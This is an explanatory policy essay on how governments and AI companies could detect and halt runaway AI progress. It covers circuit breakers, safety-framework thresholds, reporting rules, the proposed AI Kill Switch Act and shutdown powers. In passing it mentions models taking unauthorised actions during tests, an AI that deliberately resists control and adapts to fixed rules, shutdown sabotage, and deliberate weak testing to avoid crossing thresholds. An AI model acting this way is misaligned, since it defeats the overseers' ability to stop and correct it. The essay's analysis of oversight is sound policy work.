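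AI progress looks easier to respond to than COVID-19 because it is slower. METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months in 2026, while early COVID-19 infections doubled roughly 40 times as fast. At the AI rate, a week's delay adds only 4% to the time horizon, and fivefold growth takes about nine months. If governments took 69 to 83 days to respond, as Italy, the United States and Britain did, they would have 37 to 51 days left of a four-month window and more than 15 months left of an eighteen-month one. But runaway progress would by definition shorten the doubling time, and nobody knows how growth in task length translates into danger.

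In most other respects, runaway AI progress looks harder to respond to. Once laboratories had a working COVID-19 test, they could count infections, and a positive result meant much the same in Milan as in London. AI researchers have no comparable test for runaway progress, as the disagreement over Anthropic's twofold speed-up showed. British ministers could see overcrowded hospitals in Italy two weeks before they ordered a lockdown, and they still hesitated. An acceleration inside an AI company might cause no visible harm until late, so officials seem unlikely to accept the evidence any faster.

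A government could also expect much less voluntary help with an AI halt than it had with a lockdown, because the incentives differ. Ordinary people had a strong reason to avoid infection, and much of the slowdown in the epidemic came from their staying at home. They could not slow AI research in the same way. No company or state gained by spreading the virus, although governments had economic reasons to delay restrictions, and police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning about the outbreak. AI developers could lose money and market share by stopping.

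The experience with testing is the part of the COVID-19 response that applies best to AI. The United States had an emergency law and used it as quickly as South Korea did, but it relied on one understaffed laboratory that had no procedures and no backup. A government planning to rely on a single evaluator to confirm an AI emergency would have the same weakness. The CDC also lost about three weeks after shipping test kits before it had finished checking them, which is a reason to be careful about rushing tools that everyone else depends on.

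Practice also helped, but mostly with similar threats. Krakovna later noted that governments generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than they had to the original virus, though Britain had delayed restrictions against the earlier Alpha variant partly to avoid cancelling Christmas. The American and Korean emergency laws each worked best in the kind of crisis that had inspired them. So far the AI incidents that have most alarmed governments have involved hacking, and the US government uses a test of hacking ability to decide which models to review before release. That preparation may be of little use against an acceleration of AI research, just as South Korea's testing law was of little use for approving vaccines.

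## Triggers, powers and plans arranged in advance

South Korea authorised COVID-19 tests quickly in 2020 because it had changed its rules after an earlier outbreak. Governments and companies could prepare for an AI emergency in the same way, which could shorten every stage of a response. Reporting duties shorten detection, and agreed thresholds shorten assessment. A pre-authorised trigger removes the decision stage. Trained staff and rehearsed procedures speed up implementation and verification.

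### How stock-market circuit breakers work

US stock exchanges have used a pre-authorized trigger since 1988. A circuit breaker stops all share trading in the country for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops trading for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%.

In March 2020, as investors reacted to COVID-19, the index reached the 7% threshold four times.

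| Date in 2020 | Halt began | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

Each halt took effect within seconds. Computers recalculate the index continuously, so there is almost no detection delay, and assessment only requires comparing two numbers. The exchanges' software then stops matching buyers with sellers without anyone having to make a decision during a panic, and every trader can see that trading has stopped.

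Regulators had made the decision slowly, years earlier. They introduced the first circuit breakers a year after the crash of October 1987. In May 2010 prices plunged and recovered within minutes without triggering the breakers, and regulators then took almost three years to bring the current thresholds into force.

On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped, so the halts did not end the fall in prices. Each halt gave investors 15 minutes to think. The index never reached the 13% threshold, but nobody knows whether it would have without the halts.

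### Finding a number for AI

An AI version would need a number that everyone accepts, and there isn't one. Share prices come from public trades, but the best evidence of faster AI research is in companies' private records. Even people with access to those records can disagree, as METR and Anthropic did over whether Anthropic's research had doubled in speed.

A market halt also causes little disruption and ends automatically. Stopping a training run for 15 minutes would achieve nothing. A useful AI halt would have to last weeks, and someone would have to decide when to end it.

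Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that automatic breakers suit accidents, such as AI agents interacting too fast for people to follow, because breaking the connection stops the trouble. An AI system that deliberately resists control can adapt to a fixed rule, so for that case he recommends planned escalation, from closer monitoring to shutting down networks and, at the extreme, power supplies. Runaway progress might begin as neither kind of incident, because a company would be speeding up its research on purpose.

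Some triggers avoid the measurement problem by depending on an event. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule under which monitoring software pages staff when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. London's Metropolitan Railway had a similar rule in 1898, according to Perez. A driver who ran over a small explosive warning charge had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. Under both rules, people stop when they are unsure, so uncertainty does not prolong the assessment stage.

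### Thresholds in companies' safety frameworks

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out what they will do when their models reach certain capabilities. They test each model for dangerous skills, compare the results with their thresholds, and add safeguards at each level. OpenAI has committed to halt further development at the Critical level, the highest in its framework, until it has specified adequate safeguards.

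One such threshold has led to a partial halt. On the evening of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also told the US government that it would delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

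OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level, and said its safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI had already restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August. If the company had waited for confirmation before pausing, the pause would have started about 26 days later. A trigger that requires only a serious possibility of danger can therefore start a response weeks earlier, but it also causes more false alarms.

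The halt was narrower than the framework's wording suggests, because some training of Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI itself also judged whether the model had crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards were adequate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework.

Other pauses have followed incidents rather than thresholds. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that staff whom Anthropic moved to security work had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs. Perez notes that the company also rolled back some training in February and froze some in April, but disclosed neither until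 August.

In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, one test for Critical self-improvement is whether a model makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. If the window for responding were four months, waiting for a model to pass this test could use up most of it. The framework's alternative test, a superhuman AI research scientist, could give an earlier warning, but there is no agreed way to recognise one.

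Companies have also weakened their promises to pause. Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. The July 2026 version commits it to delay development as needed in only two of three scenarios for what competitors are doing. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The companies argue that a careful developer achieves little by stopping while others continue. This is reasonable, but the exceptions make the promises least dependable during a race, when the danger is greatest.

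### Reporting deadlines

Reporting rules can give a government evidence before it has to decide anything. The table combines the deadlines in California's SB 53 with those that Zhang and colleagues give for New York's RAISE Act and the EU code of practice.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
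| RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

Even the 15-day deadline takes up only an eighth of a four-month window. The larger problem is that a sudden rise in research speed doesn't count as any of these kinds of incident. SB 53 does require large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Officials might learn of an acceleration from these summaries, but three months is most of a four-month window.

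Officials also need to be able to act on what they learn. Companies report to California's Office of Emergency Services and to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Perez points out that neither state's law specifies what the office should do after receiving a report or gives it the power to stop a model.

### Who has the power to stop an AI system

In Perez's study of AI incidents, nobody stopped the system in 972 of 1,213 cases, or about 80%. The study also records who stopped the system in the other cases, and what was missing when nobody did. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents independently. They agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, and in about 60% on whether stopping it had been feasible. Perez resolved the disagreements using rules he had set beforehand.

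Of the 241 systems that were stopped, companies withdrew or suspended 76 themselves. Government agencies stopped 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Automatic technical cut-offs, the closest thing to a circuit breaker, stopped only 32.

In 340 of the unstopped incidents, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In another 506, the means existed but nobody had the legal authority to require their use, and in 126 the technology was missing. But for AI agents and other highly autonomous systems, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. The figure of 506 depends heavily on Perez's choice to count deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem.

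Perez then examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems, and only three of those apply while a system is running. Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must have a stop function, but no public authority can order anyone to use it. A South Korean law lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, but it doesn't create a body to coordinate the shutdown. None of the forty covers the servers, chips or power supply, or fully specifies when a system may restart.

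Aviation regulators have a much clearer power. The US Federal Aviation Administration used an existing emergency power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the aircraft's second fatal crash and before investigators had established the cause. But the grounding came 135 days after the first crash, so if the regulator had had only four months to act from that crash, it would have been too late. A standing power saves the time needed to pass a law, but somebody still has to decide to use it. The regulator lifted the ban after 20 months, and airlines had to make specified repairs before flying the aircraft again.

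### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a similar power over AI on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill's text has a drafting date of 13 July, so the sponsors already had it ready when the public became interested, although DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) presents it as a response to the breach.

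The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the companies offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring those companies to keep the ability to cut off users and shut down their systems. The companies would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

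After such an incident, the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown or a milder measure. The company would have to preserve the model's parameters and confirm that it had obeyed, which officials would then verify. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. A company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

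These terms would make the decision and verification stages short. But the bill defines an incident as something that has already happened, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown or unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people. Faster AI research would not qualify. The definition also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach itself. The bill does not clearly cover training runs or models that developers keep for internal use, either. Like every other pending bill, it will expire on 3 January unless Congress passes it first.

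### A compulsory wait before new models do AI research

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the 30 November 2026 essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, Amodei suggested a different kind of trigger, a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build stronger ones. Anthropic's own trial wait is 14 days.

The trigger would be the end of training, a date that the company knows and an auditor can check. Officials would not have to show that the model was dangerous, or even notice that progress had accelerated. The four-week test that the EU code recommends would leave 32 to 62 days to repeat doubtful tests and decide what to do.

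The wait would also slow the feedback loop directly. If each new model made research 50% faster than the last, the simple formula used for Anthropic's delay gives a loss of 20 to 30 days of progress per model. If each model doubled the speed of research, the loss would be 30 to 45 days.

Companies might evade the rule by redefining when training ends. They could use a nearly finished checkpoint for research, or gradually update an old model without announcing a new one. A workable law would have to cover checkpoints and limit how much a model can improve before a new wait begins. Like the AI Futures Project's age limit, it would depend on capable auditors.

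### National plans and ready-made agreements

China has gone furthest in including AI in national emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that need monitoring. Guidelines issued that September sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and divide the response into prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery. Zhang and colleagues think China's measures for reducing catastrophic risk during AI development are underdeveloped, because its rules deal mainly with harmful content and security. They recommend adding tests for dangerous capabilities, with thresholds set in advance.

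Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* says China is the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. It warns that Australia might treat an AI emergency as a cyberattack by default. That would put the cybersecurity minister in charge even if no hacking was involved, for example if a model gave someone instructions for a biological weapon. The people handling the crisis might then be meeting the AI companies and data-centre operators for the first time.

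Researchers in the United States identified similar gaps before the incidents of 2026. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) described a hypothetical company whose AI made research two to three times faster, then ten times faster. In this scenario, some employees were alarmed but did not know whom in government to tell. The paper recommended regular interviews with staff, a hotline answered by specialists, government auditors inside companies, and written plans with agreed triggers and regular drills. Evaluators have since begun working inside Anthropic, but they are there at the company's invitation and are not government employees.

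A year later, the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on warning signs, and that developers practise their procedures for raising the alarm. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommended contingency plans, enough money for CAISI to act as the government's technical centre, and planning for compulsory testing in case voluntary testing failed. The voluntary accord that President Trump and leading AI companies signed in September 2026 recommends controls and audits, but Perez found nothing in it about halting an AI system.

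Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, applies the same reasoning to treaties. Governments had a draft amendment on refrigerant gases years before they could agree to it, and this helped them conclude the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2016. For AI, Chatham House recommends settling the main duties and wording now, in separate parts that governments can combine to suit a crisis, and relying on existing bodies for enforcement. It accepts that a draft is useful only if leaders want an agreement when the crisis comes. If they do, the draft would save them from negotiating every definition in the few weeks available.

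### How long the preparations take

Most of these arrangements take months or years of work once someone has authorised and paid for them. The lead times below are rough estimates based on comparable cases.

| Preparation | Lead time | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors inside companies | 3 to 6 months | Anthropic took up to eleven weeks to admit evaluators it wanted |
| Secure channel between governments | 3 to 10 months | The US–Soviet hotline opened about ten months after the Cuban crisis |
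| Exercises | 3 to 6 months for the first, 1 to 2 years to fix its faults and repeat it | The main US cyberattack exercise takes place about every two years |
| Trained staff | 1 to 2 years | Airport screeners, with a simpler job, were in place 434 days after September 11 |
| Chip records | 1 to 3 years | New sales are easy to record, but older chips are hard to find |

Anthropic's proposed federal law would give companies six months to hire an independent evaluator, according to The Decoder. That is longer than a four-month window. Records of new chip sales would cover a growing share of the world's AI computing power even if nobody searched for old chips. If that computing power doubled every year, the records would cover half of it after one year and seven-eighths after three.

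Several of these preparations can proceed in parallel, so a government that started them all together might finish in two to three years. Auditors and a secure channel could be ready well before that and would be useful even without the rest.

### False alarms and bad thresholds

Any trigger sensitive enough to catch a real emergency early will sometimes cause an unnecessary halt. If officials checked a trigger every month and 2% of checks gave a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years would be 70% (1 − 0.98^60). A halt can also do damage that continues after it is lifted. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. Perez notes that rigs left the area and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

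The best protection against false alarms is to keep automatic halts short and require a decision to extend them, as market regulators do. At the earlier estimate of $6 million a day for 100,000 idle chips, a two-week halt caused by a false alarm would cost $84 million, or less if the company used the chips to serve customers. A frontier developer could survive that loss.

Fixed thresholds also go out of date. The first US circuit breakers were set in points on the Dow Jones index, and in 1988 the lower threshold of 250 points meant a fall of about 12%. Regulators had raised it to 350 points by October 1997, but share prices had risen so much that a 4.5% fall stopped trading. Regulators switched to percentages the following year. AI thresholds would go out of date faster, so they need a fixed date for revision and someone with the power to revise them sooner.

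People may change their behaviour as they approach a threshold. In January 2016, China introduced stock-market circuit breakers that briefly paused trading after a 5% move and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. Investors rushed to sell while they still could, the market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators abandoned the system. AI companies could likewise hurry to finish a training run before a limit applied, split one run into two smaller ones, or put little effort into tests that might show a model had crossed a threshold. Using several different triggers, and having outside evaluators run some of the tests, would make these tactics harder but not impossible.

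### Misused powers and unpractised plans

A government could use a standing power to halt AI for political ends. According to Anthropic, the order against Fable 5 gave no specific details of the security concern. Critics suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge. Emergency powers can also last much longer than the emergency. US presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since Jimmy Carter declared it in 1979.

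Perez proposes that each order state its reasons and the conditions for restarting, allow a quick appeal, and expire soon unless officials show again that it is necessary. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for appeals but sets no expiry date for orders. Iran's example suggests that officials should not be able to renew their own orders indefinitely, so a court or Congress should have to approve any long extension. A government without a proper power might still act, as the US government did in June 2026, but with fewer of these protections.

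Plans can also fail because nobody has practised them, or because nobody fixed the faults that practice revealed. In October 2016 British officials rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and concluded that the country was not ready for one. Many of the recommended changes were still unfinished when COVID-19 arrived.

US stock exchanges' rules require certain large trading firms to join at least one industry-wide test of the circuit breakers each year. In a similar exercise for AI, officials could phone every frontier developer without notice on a weekend, ask each to stop a real but unimportant training job, and measure how long it takes to get proof that the chips have stopped.
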